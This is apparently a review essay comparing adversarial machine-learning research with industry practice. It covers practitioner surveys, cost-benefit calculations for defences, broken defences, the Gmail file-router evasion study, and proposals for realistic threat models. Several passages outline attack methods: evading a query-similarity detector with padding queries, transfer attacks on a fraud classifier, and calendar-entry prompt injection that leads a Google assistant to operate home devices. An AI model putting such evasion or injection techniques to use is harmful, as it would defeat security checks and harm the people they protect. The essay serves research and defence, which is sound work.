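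Knowing about attacks doesn't seem to have made people expect one. The paper reports no significant difference between the groups in how likely they thought their own systems were to be attacked in the next twelve months. This result is shaky, because the averages printed for the comparison are around 5 on a scale of 1 to 5. But people can think an attack is relevant in principle and unlikely this year, and those who have studied attacks may be especially likely to think so.

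Respondents who thought an attack on their systems was likely rated poisoning and evasion as more relevant than others did (p = 0.002 and 0.003). Those who said someone had already circumvented their systems didn't rate any attack significantly higher, but there were only 24 of them, and few described an attack on a model.

Other studies suggest that many practitioners know little about these attacks, but don't show that they are wrong about the risk. *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2021; first titled *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning*) reports 15 interviews in which practitioners often confused the security of machine learning with unrelated threats and defences. The practitioners also thought about whole workflows, while most researchers think about single models. The confusion could lead a company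 to buy the wrong defence, but thinking about whole workflows may be an advantage, since most known attackers have got in through the software, accounts and people around a model.

Boenisch, Battis and colleagues surveyed practitioners' awareness of security and privacy in *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*. According to *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, the 83 participants had low awareness overall, though those who developed models scored higher than those who only applied them. But the score also covered general cybersecurity and machine learning, so a low score doesn't show that a participant had considered a particular attack and misjudged it.

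A company may also leave a model undefended without anyone having dismissed the threat. For *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and data engineers about what stopped them from defending their models. They identified three barriers: companies gave staff little motivation or teaching on the subject, staff couldn't properly assess the risk, and the company's structure and goals favoured other work. An engineer at such a company might worry about evasion and still do nothing, because nobody has given them time to work on it.

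### Twelve professionals and six tests

Kakkad and colleagues report that professionals with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, which could mean that people without such a background have a blind spot. But the survey had only 12 respondents, and neither result for security background would be significant after a correction for the paper's six tests, which lowers the threshold to about 0.008. The only p-value in the table that meets this threshold is the 0.001 for an education in privacy.

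The text of the paper agrees with its table about privacy. It says that privacy education was correlated with concern and that work experience in privacy was not. But the appendix contradicts the 0.001. It gives these answers to a question about how relevant security is to machine learning:

| Education in privacy | Extremely relevant | Moderately relevant | Relevant, but not interdependent | Total |
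|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| No | 3 | 4 | 0 | 7 |

The formula printed under these counts gives 0.177, not 0.001. The 0.177 is the probability of getting exactly this table if education and answers were unrelated, not a p-value. To get the p-value, Fisher's exact test, which the researchers used, adds the probabilities of this table and every other table that is no more likely. That sum is about 0.73, so the only result that seemed to survive the correction is not significant.

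The other tests contain the same mistake. When calculated correctly from the printed counts, the p-value is about 0.80 for experience in security and about 0.07 for education in security. None of the six p-values is below 0.05, even without a correction.

Again contrary to expectation, people who had studied security were less likely to call it extremely relevant to machine learning. One of the seven who had studied it did, and the other six called it moderately relevant. Of the five who hadn't studied it, three called it extremely relevant. The sample is too small to show that studying security makes people complacent, but these answers give no evidence that it makes them more concerned.

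Two smaller results illustrate how people might worry about something they know little about. Of the eight participants with experience of neural networks, only one had worked with generative adversarial networks, yet four thought these might have security problems. Four also thought so about convolutional networks, which seven of the eight had used. The word "adversarial" may have influenced them, although here it refers to two models trained against each other, not to an attacker.

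In a second study, 15 students tried two security exercises. Afterwards, more of them disagreed with the statement that machine learning and security were unrelated. But none completed the harder exercise, which was to poison a chatbot's training data. The study had no comparison group, so the exercises may not have caused the change. If they did, they made the students more aware of a link between the two fields without showing them that they could carry out the attack themselves.

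### When is a defence worth its cost?

A person can misunderstand an attack and still be right not to pay for a defence. The earlier cost comparison, C < p × L, assumes that a defence would prevent the whole loss, but most prevent only part of it. If s is the share prevented, the defence pays for itself only if

p > C / (s × L).

In an example with invented figures, a defence against poisoning costs $60,000 a year and would prevent 80% of the $500,000 loss from an attack. Buying it saves money on average only if the yearly chance of an attack is above 60,000 / (0.8 × 500,000), or 15%, which is about one attack every seven years.

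The company could instead remove access to the training data from everyone who doesn't need it. If this costs $5,000 a year in staff time and prevents half of the loss, it saves money on average when the yearly chance of an attack is above 5,000 / (0.5 × 500,000), or 2%, which is one attack in fifty years. The next table shows the average yearly gain or loss from each choice, assuming that the larger defence would still prevent 80% of any loss remaining after the access fix.

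| Yearly chance of attack | $60,000 defence | $5,000 access fix | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −$56,000 | −$2,500 | −$60,500 |
| 5% | −$40,000 | +$7,500 | −$42,500 |
| 20% | +$20,000 | +$45,000 | +$25,000 |

Even if the chance of attack is 20%, the company does best with the access fix alone. The fix leaves only $250,000 of the loss to prevent, so the larger defence pays for itself only if the chance of attack is above 30%. The access fix would probably also prevent some thefts and accidents unrelated to attacks on models, a benefit not included in the table.

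Whether someone is wrong to dismiss an attack therefore depends on the price of the defence against it. A manager who refuses the $60,000 defence only has to believe that attacks will come less often than about once every seven years. Refusing the access fix means believing they will come less often than once in fifty years, which is much harder to justify when nobody knows the true rate.

The calculation also counts only the company's own loss. If membership inference revealed that a customer was in debt, the customer would suffer most of the harm, and the company might lose almost nothing. A defence could then be well worth having for customers even if it were a bad investment for the company. A company might also reasonably pay more than the calculation would justify to avoid a loss that would bankrupt it.

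### Are robust models worth it?

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, use a similar calculation to argue that most companies don't immediately need robust models, meaning models that an attacker can't easily subvert. Their paper first appeared in 2023, and they presented it at a conference in 2025. They also account for the extra mistakes that robust models usually make on ordinary inputs, which the example above leaves out.

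Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and q the share of all inputs that are attacks. Suppose that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on everything else. The ordinary model is then wrong on a share of inputs equal to

(1 − q)(1 − A) + q = 1 − A + qA,

and the robust model is wrong on 1 − A + z. If every error costs the same, the robust model is better only if z is smaller than qA. In the example Raff and colleagues give, the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, so the robust model has to be more than 94.05% accurate. If making the model robust cost ten points of accuracy, more than 10.5% of inputs would have to be attacks.

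The result changes a lot if attacks cost more than ordinary errors. If each successful attack cost ten times as much, the robust model in the same example could lose up to 8.7 points and still break even. Raff and colleagues accept that the difference can be much larger, since, for example, a borrower who receives a loan by mistake may pay it back, while a criminal may move the money to a country that won't cooperate. But they also point out that training a robust model can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing, and that a company needs this extra computing again each time it retrains.

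They rate how realistic each kind of attack is against an average company. They call evasion realistic when the attacker has limited knowledge of the model. In their view, all white-box attacks are impractical because an attacker with that much access usually has an easier option. Someone who wanted to change a patient's diagnosis, for instance, could edit the medical record instead of the scan. They consider model stealing and the extraction of training data to be problems that other tools can solve, and they consider poisoning unrealistic.

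These ratings nearly reverse the results of the 2020 interviews, in which organisations ranked poisoning first and adversarial examples last among the attacks that anyone picked. If Raff and colleagues are right, practitioners were mistaken mainly in what they feared. But the ratings are Raff and colleagues' own judgements, and some now look doubtful. They argue that an attacker usually finds it easier to build a model than to steal one, but Anthropic alleges that three companies held millions of exchanges with its models to copy them. The case in which the partner's employees sabotaged the labels on training data also casts doubt on the rating for poisoning, though Raff and colleagues do mention that an attacker could get hired as a labeller.

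They mainly advise looking for cheaper defences outside the model. A company can cryptographically sign each training record and its label, so that any later change to either is obvious. It can also require a credit card or a registered key to query the model, or retrain the model every few months so that an attack developed on the old version may fail on the new one.

They also recommend that every company carefully check a random sample of its model's decisions. This helps assess the claim that nobody would bother to attack, because the company can learn from the sample without having to recognise an attack. If 2% of the sampled decisions are wrong, successful attacks probably make up no more than about 2% of all decisions, whatever caused the errors. But a sample of a thousand would almost certainly miss an attacker who needed to succeed only once in a million decisions.

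A case described by Raff and colleagues shows that a company can be right to reject a robust model but still need to defend against the attack. A Chinese government tax office used facial recognition to approve invoices. Criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass as other people, and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues recommend requiring people to register in person and receive a cryptographic key to prove their identity. Dismissing the threat would have been an expensive mistake, but the tax office could have prevented much of the fraud without making the facial recognition model more robust.

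Raff and colleagues make several exceptions to their advice. Governments face attackers with enormous resources, financial institutions offer attackers large rewards, and companies whose models many other businesses use could expose all those businesses at once. Robust models also make sense when customers receive a copy of the model, or after a thief has stolen a company's data. In one case, researchers took apart an antivirus product and found text that its model treated as a sign of a safe file. Adding that text to malware made the product classify it as harmless. Raff and colleagues see a more robust model as one of the few workable remedies there, because anyone could obtain the product.

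The payments company belongs with the financial institutions, so it can't dismiss evasion of its fraud classifier on the grounds that criminals have easier ways in. Other companies may not be able to rely on that argument forever, either. Raff and colleagues expect that if a company keeps improving its ordinary security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in. A respondent who dismissed evasion in 2022 because stealing passwords was easier would have to reconsider once the company had made its passwords much harder to steal.

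## Why study attacks that have not been seen in use?

Research on strong attackers has shown that many defences didn't work, and in 2025 it uncovered a weakness in Gmail that Google then fixed. These are good reasons to study attacks that criminals aren't known to use, but they don't justify every assumption in the literature. Some of the sharpest criticism of those assumptions comes from people who publish attacks themselves.

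### Testing against the worst case

Researchers assume white-box access mainly to test against the worst case, and weaker tests have often misled them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed, without proof, that their defences resisted an attacker who had the model's parameters. Athalye and colleagues broke six completely and one partially, while staying within the designers' limits on how much an input could be changed. The other two defences both trained the model on altered images, as Mądry and colleagues had done.

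The seven broken defences had made the gradient hard to use without making the model much harder to fool. A defence might round each brightness value in an image to one of a few levels. Rounding has no useful derivative, so a gradient attack stalls, but the images that fool the model still exist. Athalye and colleagues ran the model with the rounding in place, but calculated the gradient as if the rounding had changed nothing. This gradient is slightly wrong but points in roughly the right direction. Another defence resized each image at random and added a random border. Its designers had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random versions of the image, and the model's accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

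They also list signs that a test is too weak. If random guesses find a harmful change that the gradient attack missed, or an attacker who can't see the model does better than one who can, then the gradient attack is failing.

One of the seven papers contained such a sign. Its defence recoded each brightness value as a row of ones and zeros. When its designers combined this with training on altered images, they reported 80% accuracy under a white-box attack but only 67% under changes computed on a different model. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 30%, which is worse than the same kind of training achieves without the recoding. The weak test therefore overstated the protection even against attackers without the parameters, so it would also have misled a company that expected only such attackers.

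Researchers continued to make these mistakes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reported that other researchers quickly showed most proposed defences to be flawed. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes Sabre, a defence accepted at a leading security conference. Between one and three bugs had distorted its original tests, and fixing them took changes to one to three lines of code. The paper puts Sabre's actual robustness at 0%, compared with a claimed figure of over 90%.

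But these tests find only the worst change below a chosen size, which may not be the worst thing that can happen to the system. Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022), in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, point out that such size limits may be meaningless for data other than images. An attacker can add many bytes to the end of a malicious program without affecting how it runs, while one misplaced byte elsewhere can break it. They propose listing the changes that keep the program working and searching for the most damaging combination, which is still a worst-case test but is limited to changes an attacker could make.

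Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues object in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) that the tests also leave out the system around the model. Athalye and colleagues had argued against artificially limiting an attacker to a few thousand attempts. Eykholt and colleagues answer that a company can notice repeated attempts, as a login page does when it locks an account after several wrong passwords.

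To test this, they ran two attacks on image classifiers, 100 times each, and every run succeeded. They then added a detector that compared each new query with the previous 50 and raised an alarm if it was too similar to any of them. With the detector in place, the white-box attack succeeded 7 times in 100 against a model trained on altered images, and the black-box attack succeeded 13 times.

The white-box result means little, because an attacker with the parameters can work on a private copy. A black-box attacker can send harmless queries between the suspicious ones until the detector's memory no longer holds the suspicious ones. Without a detector, the black-box attack took about 15 rounds on average, so putting 50 harmless queries into each of the 14 gaps between rounds would add 700. That would be easy on a system with no query limit, but only about a quarter of the respondents in the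 2023 access survey definitely allowed that many. Eykholt and colleagues accept that attackers can get past the detector, but argue that slowing them down gives the company time to respond.

### Warnings that came true and warnings that didn't

Research can also warn people about an attack before criminals use it, and prompt injection is the best example. By early 2023, researchers were describing instructions hidden in outside material, and by 2024 they had the InjecAgent and AgentDojo benchmarks. The Copilot flaw became public in 2025, and reports of web pages with malicious instructions for agents followed in 2026.

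It is harder to show that researchers were ahead of practitioners, and any lead was probably short. The 2020 and 2022 surveys didn't cover prompt injection, and OWASP already ranked it first in its 2025 list.

Older research on evasion may have served as a more general warning. Eykholt and colleagues call prompt injection and jailbreaking the new face of evasion. Anyone who had followed a decade of broken defences for image classifiers had good reason to doubt that developers could simply train a language model to ignore hostile text. But researchers had learned that lesson by about 2018, so it doesn't explain why they needed thousands more papers on small changes to images.

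To judge how well researchers predict attacks, we also have to count the predicted attacks that never occurred. Attacks using altered traffic signs may be an example. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign-recognition system in real driving conditions, and claims this was the first successful physical attack on a commercial classifier. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports tests of published attacks on a larger set of commercial systems. Some attacks worked every time against particular functions, but the overall success rate was much lower than expected.

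One likely reason is that many commercial driving systems remember signs they have detected. An attacker might have to keep a stop sign hidden for the car's whole approach, because the car could remember the sign after detecting it just once. Earlier tests on academic models mostly missed this because they didn't include the rest of the car's software.

Neither study shows whether anyone has used altered signs to cause harm, and Apruzzese and colleagues had found no real incident involving adversarial examples by 2022. Someone who wants drivers to miss a stop sign can also take it down. Still, manufacturers may have improved their systems because of the research, and a rare attack may not have happened yet. Prompt injection shows that research can give early warning, but we can't tell how often it does without a count of how many predicted attacks later occurred.

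### A few bytes in Gmail

The best evidence that gradient methods can reach a major product is *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, October 2025), which studied how Gmail checks attachments. A fast scanner first looks for known malware. Routers then identify each file's type and send it to a scanner for that type. One router is a neural network called Magika, which reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. If the routers misclassify a malicious PDF as another type of file, it never reaches the PDF scanner, so the attacker doesn't have to fool that scanner.

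The researchers had white-box access because Google had published Magika and was using the same parameters in Gmail. They adapted greedy coordinate gradient, an attack on language models, to choose which bytes to change in parts of a file that don't affect how it works, such as comments. Across seven common file types, changing 13 bytes made Magika misidentify the file type in 90% of cases, and with more changes the attack always worked.

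The 90% figure describes Magika alone, so it is not the share of malware that would have got through Gmail. It may also rest on only about 70 files, since the researchers' standard test set had ten files of each type. They tested Gmail's whole pipeline with a single malicious PDF. Gmail seemed to send any file with a ".pdf" extension straight to the PDF scanner, so they removed the extension as well as changing the bytes. Gmail then delivered the file to their own second account. A victim would still have to open a file with no extension, which worked on one version of Linux, but other computers might not have known which program to use.

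Keeping the new parameters secret would not have fixed the problem. When the researchers attacked a second model, trained in the same way from a different random start, changing ten bytes still worked 35% of the time. Training several substitute models and fooling them all at once raised the success rate to nearly that of a direct attack. Training Magika on altered files gave some protection, but its accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97%, and to below 90% when the training covered changes of 15 bytes.

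Google adopted a different fix, in which Gmail scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. It uses only one round of a standard encryption method, because more rounds would hide the patterns the model needs. A change that fools a substitute model trained with another key usually fails against Gmail, because Gmail scrambles it differently. Even a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. The fix adds less than a microsecond per file. It wouldn't stop someone who had stolen the key or could send Gmail enough test files.

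Nasr and colleagues agree that real attackers have rarely used gradients, and they report no case of a criminal exploiting this weakness. But they found it in a very widely used product, and an easy repair followed.

Other products have been vulnerable too. Demetrio and colleagues say that malware they had altered to fool other detectors also got past some well-known commercial ones. Eykholt and colleagues describe a case in which the email security company Proofpoint attached its model's scores to the messages it scanned. Researchers sent many emails, trained a copy of the model on the scores, and used the copy to design messages that would get past the original. Proofpoint hadn't published its model, but the scores revealed enough to allow a white-box attack on a copy.

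### Where the attack is impractical

A network intrusion detector, which monitors traffic for signs of an attack, is a much harder target. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) reviews research published since 2022 and describes what an attacker would need. elShehaby and Matrawy first released the paper in 2023 and still call the current version a draft.

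An outside attacker normally can't see the detector's parameters or its alerts. The detector also uses figures computed from the traffic, such as how long a connection lasts, so the attacker has to guess which figures it uses and then send packets that produce the right values. Some figures depend on the target's replies, which the attacker doesn't control. Others are linked, so the attacker can't, for instance, make a connection last longer while shortening the gaps between packets in both directions. A packet with a false length in its header gets discarded, and changing a packet's contents may make the attack harmless.

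elShehaby and Matrawy don't say that evasion is impossible. They think an attacker might make random changes, look for indirect signs of the detector's decisions, or train a substitute model on similar data. They also report that regular retraining can weaken gradient-based attacks, even without a special defence.

The differences from Gmail are mostly differences in access.

| | Gmail's file router | A typical intrusion detector |
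|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Public before the fix | Private |
| What the model reads | Bytes from the attacker's own file | Figures computed from traffic in both directions |
| What the attacker can observe | Whether a message arrives | Usually nothing direct |
| What must still work | The malicious file | The connection and the attack it carries |

The payments company's fraud classifier is closer to the intrusion detector, although a thief does at least learn whether a purchase went through.

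A later draft by the same researchers shows why strong tests can be useful even for systems that will never face a strong attacker, though it is not independent support for their argument. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) tested about 2,200 versions of a detector against an attacker with full knowledge of the model, an assumption they call highly unrealistic. They recommend a simple network with one hidden layer and about 30 inputs. At the largest change shown in their comparison, attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time against this network and more than half the time against deeper networks that had been trained to resist attacks.

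The researchers attribute this resistance partly to gradient masking. Many units in the network have a gradient of exactly zero, so the attack has less information to use. But Athalye and colleagues had shown that masking can make a defence look much stronger than it is. elShehaby and Matrawy used three standard gradient attacks, none designed to get around masking, so their simple network may be easier to fool than their results suggest.

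### Could AI agents make these attacks cheap?

Criminals may avoid gradient methods partly because these methods take expertise, which AI agents could supply. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tested whether agents could break defences against adversarial examples. The best agent broke 18 of 24 defences written as exercises, but only 9 of 51 in code from real research projects. It followed a four-step procedure designed by the researchers, and earlier general-purpose coding agents had broken none.

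*Claudini* (2026) reports that agents produced attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, though few of the ideas were new. Agents have improved quickly, so the 2025 results probably understate what they can do now.

However, attackers who use agents still need access to the target. Both tests gave the agents a lot of information about their targets, and an agent can't calculate a gradient from parameters it doesn't have. AI also makes other crimes easier. The same agent could write phishing emails or look for badly configured servers, so even if gradient attacks became much easier, other attacks might still be easier. There appears to be no known case of criminals using agents to design gradient attacks.

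Defenders face fewer obstacles than attackers because they already have access to their own models. If expert attacks become cheap to run, a company that cannot afford a specialist may be able to test its defences properly.

### Why researchers stay with familiar problems

Some researchers who broke defences also want the field to change its targets. In a 2021 talk, *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini asked whether the field had produced any real attacks yet. He judged examples by whether they had new ideas, attacked a real system and used a realistic threat model. Several had new ideas but failed at least one of the other two tests, while an example about ad blocking met all three.

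Carlini urged researchers to attack real systems under realistic conditions and suggested content filters and malware detectors as targets. An attacker might get almost no queries to a malware detector, and limits on the size of a change wouldn't matter. He had helped to break the defences in 2018, so he wasn't arguing for weaker tests. He later worked on the Gmail study, which followed much of his advice.

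Eykholt and colleagues complain that reviewers expect defences to be almost perfect but accept attacks with implausible assumptions. Their main example is a 2023 paper about software that detects improper access to patient records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who knows the software's parameters and at least part of the hospital's access log. In the version with partial knowledge, the attacker knows 30% of a week's log, or nearly 25,000 entries. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor who saw 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know roughly 140 entries. Someone in the IT department might know far more, but could probably bypass the software.

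They call this paper representative, but one paper can't establish that. Their publication counts are also hard to interpret. They count 21 attack papers and four defence papers on evasion at two major security conferences in 2023, but not how many of each were rejected. Reviewers may have been harsher on defences, or researchers may have submitted fewer of them.

Reviewers accepted the defence Sabre despite clear signs that its tests were flawed. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* suggests that bold claims tempt reviewers, so a defence with near-perfect results is easier to accept than one with a small improvement. Eykholt and colleagues point out that reviewers can't check results by running the experiments themselves. They could therefore easily reject a modest defence on suspicion and accept a spectacular one that has a bug.

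Clear measurements probably also keep researchers on standard problems. Anyone can compare a new attack with an old one by using a public set of images and a fixed limit on how much an attack may change them. *Position* (2025) argues that language models have made the field's problems less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. A researcher who needs a publishable result might therefore prefer to attack an image classifier, even if an office assistant matters more to companies. This explanation is plausible, but none of these papers asked researchers why they chose their topics.

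Studying real products also has practical drawbacks. Nasr and colleagues needed Gmail's permission before testing their attack on the live service. They couldn't share their proprietary training data, and they withheld the attack code from the public to keep it from criminals, though universities can ask for access. Google has since changed the model, so other researchers can't repeat the Gmail test, but they can still download the image sets that Athalye and colleagues used in 2018.

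## What would bring attack research closer to practice?

Attack research would be more useful to practitioners if papers described the whole system under attack, accounted for what the attack costs and assumed attackers with less access. Apruzzese and colleagues made similar proposals in 2022, and Grosse and colleagues used their survey to list specific attacks worth studying. Some later papers follow parts of this advice, but we can't tell how many without a new count of the literature. Companies would also have to share more about their systems and the attacks on them.

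### Describe the whole system

Apruzzese and colleagues want threat models to state what the attacker knows about each part of a system and what the attacker can do to it. For example, an attacker who has a model's parameters but knows nothing about the software that prepares its inputs has only limited knowledge of the system.

They would also drop the terms "white-box" and "black-box", because papers use them inconsistently. In one paper they quote, a white-box attacker knows the training data, and in another the attacker doesn't. A third paper uses "gray-box" for an attacker who knows almost everything except the training data. They suggest stating, for each component, whether the attacker has perfect, limited or zero knowledge of it and whether the attacker can read or change it.

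Two papers from 2025 study whole systems. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* cites the 2022 proposals and warns that an attack on a model alone may not work on the finished product. *Invitation Is All You Need!* describes attacks on a Google assistant that start with instructions hidden in a calendar entry, an email or a shared document. In one, a calendar entry leads the assistant to operate devices through Google Home. The paper also rates how likely each threat is after countermeasures are in place.

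Other researchers agree with the criticism but still test with gradient-based attacks. elShehaby and Matrawy, citing Apruzzese and colleagues, say that simple changes made without any queries are the more realistic attack on an intrusion detector. But their gradient-based tests don't show how their own detector would perform against such changes.

### Count the costs on both sides

Apruzzese and colleagues propose that researchers first estimate how likely an attack is by comparing its cost with the attacker's likely gain. Researchers would then combine this likelihood with the damage the attack would cause, and recommend a defence only if its cost is reasonable for that risk.

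They especially want papers to count human effort, which they suggest estimating from the attack code's version history. In their phishing contest, the winning pair made the fewest queries but took up to 84 person-days, compared with 12 for the person in third place.

A few recent papers report some of these costs. *Pick Your Poison* (2026), on choosing training examples for a backdoor attack, reports that a successful attack on one small benchmark took about 76 hours of computing on a graphics processor. At an assumed rental price of $2 to $3 an hour, that is $150 to $230. This figure excludes the attacker's own time and the cost of getting the examples into a company's training data. *Invitation Is All You Need!* does report how long its demonstrations took to implement, which is closer to what Apruzzese and colleagues asked for.

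Papers on defences also often leave out a usable false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that a defence wrongly flags. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) compares six published systems and finds that only three report one. If the payments company's assistant received 5,000 harmless emails a day, a rate of 1% would hold up 50 of them. The company needs to know the rate to decide whether to buy a defence.

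### One experiment, rewritten

Suppose a researcher has a copy of the payments company's fraud classifier and uses projected gradient descent to alter transactions that the classifier had blocked. The next table compares this experiment's threat model with one that follows the proposals. All figures are invented.

| | Original experiment | Rewritten experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get the classifier to approve a blocked transaction | Make as much money as possible before the banks block the cards |
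| Access | Reads all the parameters and sets every input value | Knows neither the parameters nor the cards' histories; chooses the shop, amount and time; sees only whether a purchase goes through |
| Queries | Unlimited, on the researcher's own copy | At most 90 purchases, three with each of 30 stolen cards |
| Labour | Not counted | 4 hours to plan simple tricks, or 80 hours to train a substitute model and compute a transfer attack |
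| Rest of the system | Left out | Hand-written rules, spending limits, checks for many orders to one address, and cardholders who report purchases |
| Attacker's gain | More missed frauds | The resale value of the goods, minus the cost of cards and labour |

Say each card costs the thief €20 and an hour of work is worth €25. Simple tricks, such as splitting purchases, get €200 worth of goods out of 40% of the cards. The transfer attack raises that share to 60%. The thief's profit depends on the number of cards.

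| Stolen cards | Profit from simple tricks | Profit from the transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | €1,700 | €1,000 |
| 300 | €17,900 | €28,000 |

The transfer attack fools the system more often in both cases, but a thief with 30 cards earns less from it. It brings in €40 more per card but costs €1,900 more in labour, so it becomes the better choice at 48 cards. If the company's other checks stopped half of the purchases that now succeed, the extra income would fall to €20 per card and the thief would need 95 cards.

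The company couldn't have learned from the original experiment that it should worry more about organised gangs than lone thieves. But that conclusion depends on guesses that can go out of date. If an AI agent reduced the 80 hours to 8, the transfer attack would already pay better with three cards. Apruzzese and colleagues also don't want researchers to stop studying attackers with perfect knowledge, so a paper could report both versions of its experiment.

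### Attacks that need less access

Grosse and colleagues base their research directions on the access that practitioners reported.

| Attack | What they want researchers to study |
|---|---|
| Poisoning and backdoors | Altering less than 10% of the training data; what defences give up; the risks of reusing other people's models |
| Black-box evasion | Fewer than 100 queries; attackers who can't see the outputs; transfer between models trained on different data |
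| Model stealing | Fewer than 100 queries; attackers who see outputs but can't choose the inputs |
| Membership inference | Fewer than 100 queries; attackers who can't choose the inputs; checking several records with one query |

They also recommend more work on models with few input values and many training records, and advise researchers not to rely on unlimited queries, even though many companies set no limit.

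Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, studied how attacks transfer between models trained on different data. They had been trying to test large technology companies' models and realised that they didn't know what data to train a substitute model on. They classify attacks by whether the attacker's model and the target have the same data source, architecture and class balance. These three conditions give eight scenarios, and a real attacker usually doesn't know which one applies.

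To compare the scenarios, they trained 72 image classifiers on three tasks, such as telling cats from dogs. They collected one set of images through Bing and another through Google, and used three architectures and four class balances. They then ran 12,960 tests with seven computed attacks and six simple changes, such as blurring an image or covering part of it with a black square.

Success depended heavily on the scenario and the choice of attack. The computed attacks worked much better when both models had the same architecture, and hardly worked when the architectures differed. Simple changes beat computed attacks in 24% to 30% of comparisons, depending on the task, mostly when the architectures differed. But when the task was to tell men from women, one attack designed to transfer succeeded almost every time in four of the eight scenarios.

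When only 20% of the target's training images belonged to one class, attackers could easily get images of that class misclassified as the other, but the reverse was very hard. This could matter to the payments company, because fraud is also the rare class and thieves want it to pass as the common one. However, Alecci and colleagues tested only images, let attacks alter them quite heavily, and acknowledge that their two-class tasks are far from real conditions.

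Research on model stealing has yet to follow much of this advice. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) examined 47 papers on stealing image classifiers. Only a small fraction explicitly defined a threat model, and some of those never tested it. The team sorted the papers into 24 combinations by the attacker's data (four kinds), the outputs the attacker sees (three kinds) and whether the attacker's model shares the target's architecture. A quarter of the combinations had no papers, and none had more than 11. They argue that two attacks can be compared fairly only within the same combination.

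Papers had tested attacks with fewer than 100 queries on only two datasets, both of very small images. Attacks that used no real images often needed millions of queries. Many of these papers came out before the advice to use fewer queries, so they can't show whether researchers have ignored it. Kathrin Grosse worked on both studies, so the second isn't independent support for the first.

Oliynyk and colleagues recommend that researchers report both a copy's accuracy and its fidelity, the share of inputs on which it agrees with the original. Suppose the payments company's classifier and a stolen copy each classify 95% of transactions correctly. Fidelity is 100% if they make the same mistakes and 90% if their mistakes never overlap. A competitor might care only about accuracy, but a fraudster needs a copy that makes the same mistakes as the original.

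They also ask researchers to test attacks on real commercial services and to publish failures. They recommend these tests as a supplement to controlled experiments because real services change without notice and hide details that researchers need to measure success, and because stealing a model for research could harm its owner.

### Cooperation and code

A researcher outside a company may break a product without learning why the attack worked. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attack in which researchers made Google Translate produce wrong translations by slightly changing characters, but couldn't determine whether the fault was in the model or in the software that prepared the text. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest that companies offer bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) with clear rules, assign staff to answer researchers' requests, and publish rough diagrams of their systems,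 as the paper does for Facebook's spam defences.

Some cooperation of this kind exists, such as the chatbot bounties Heaton described and the Gmail test by Nasr and colleagues. These cases don't show how easily a researcher without such contacts or a bounty programme could do the same.

Cooperation may matter even more for defences. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* gives the example of attacks that use physical signals from a neural network's hardware to extract information about the network. A university laboratory can carry out these attacks with fairly accessible equipment, but stopping them may mean redesigning the hardware, which is much harder for academics to do alone.

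The last of the 2022 proposals is for researchers to release their code and not blame each other for honest mistakes. Apruzzese and colleagues describe DeepSec, a published platform whose evaluation turned out to be flawed. Other researchers found some of the flaws because its creators had released the code. If fear of criticism had led them to keep it private, the errors would have been harder to find.

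Releasing code doesn't guarantee that anyone can use it. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) describes a study by Olszewski and colleagues of nearly 750 machine-learning papers from a decade of leading security conferences. Only 40% of the papers came with code or other materials, and 44% of those materials ran, so about 18% of all the papers had materials that ran. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) puts the share that ran at 46% and adds that only 20% of the code tested produced the published results. An average over ten years can't show whether the 2022 proposal had any effect.

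Conferences have asked volunteers to check the code, but Olszewski and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement in how much code was available or how much of it worked. The checks are optional and usually happen after a paper is accepted, so authors lose little by skipping them.

Sharing is even rarer in the neighbouring field of research that uses generative adversarial networks to detect threats. *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (2025), a review of this research, found that only 17 of 231 studies released any materials, and that none of the 289 publications it included had tested a system in sustained real use.

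### What companies could provide

Researchers can't build realistic threat models unless companies describe the attacks they see. A useful incident report would cover the same six points as the rewritten threat model: what the attacker wanted, what access they had, how many attempts they made, how much work it took, which other defences they met and what they gained. A company may not know all of this, but even the number of attempts would help researchers set a realistic limit on how many an attacker can make.

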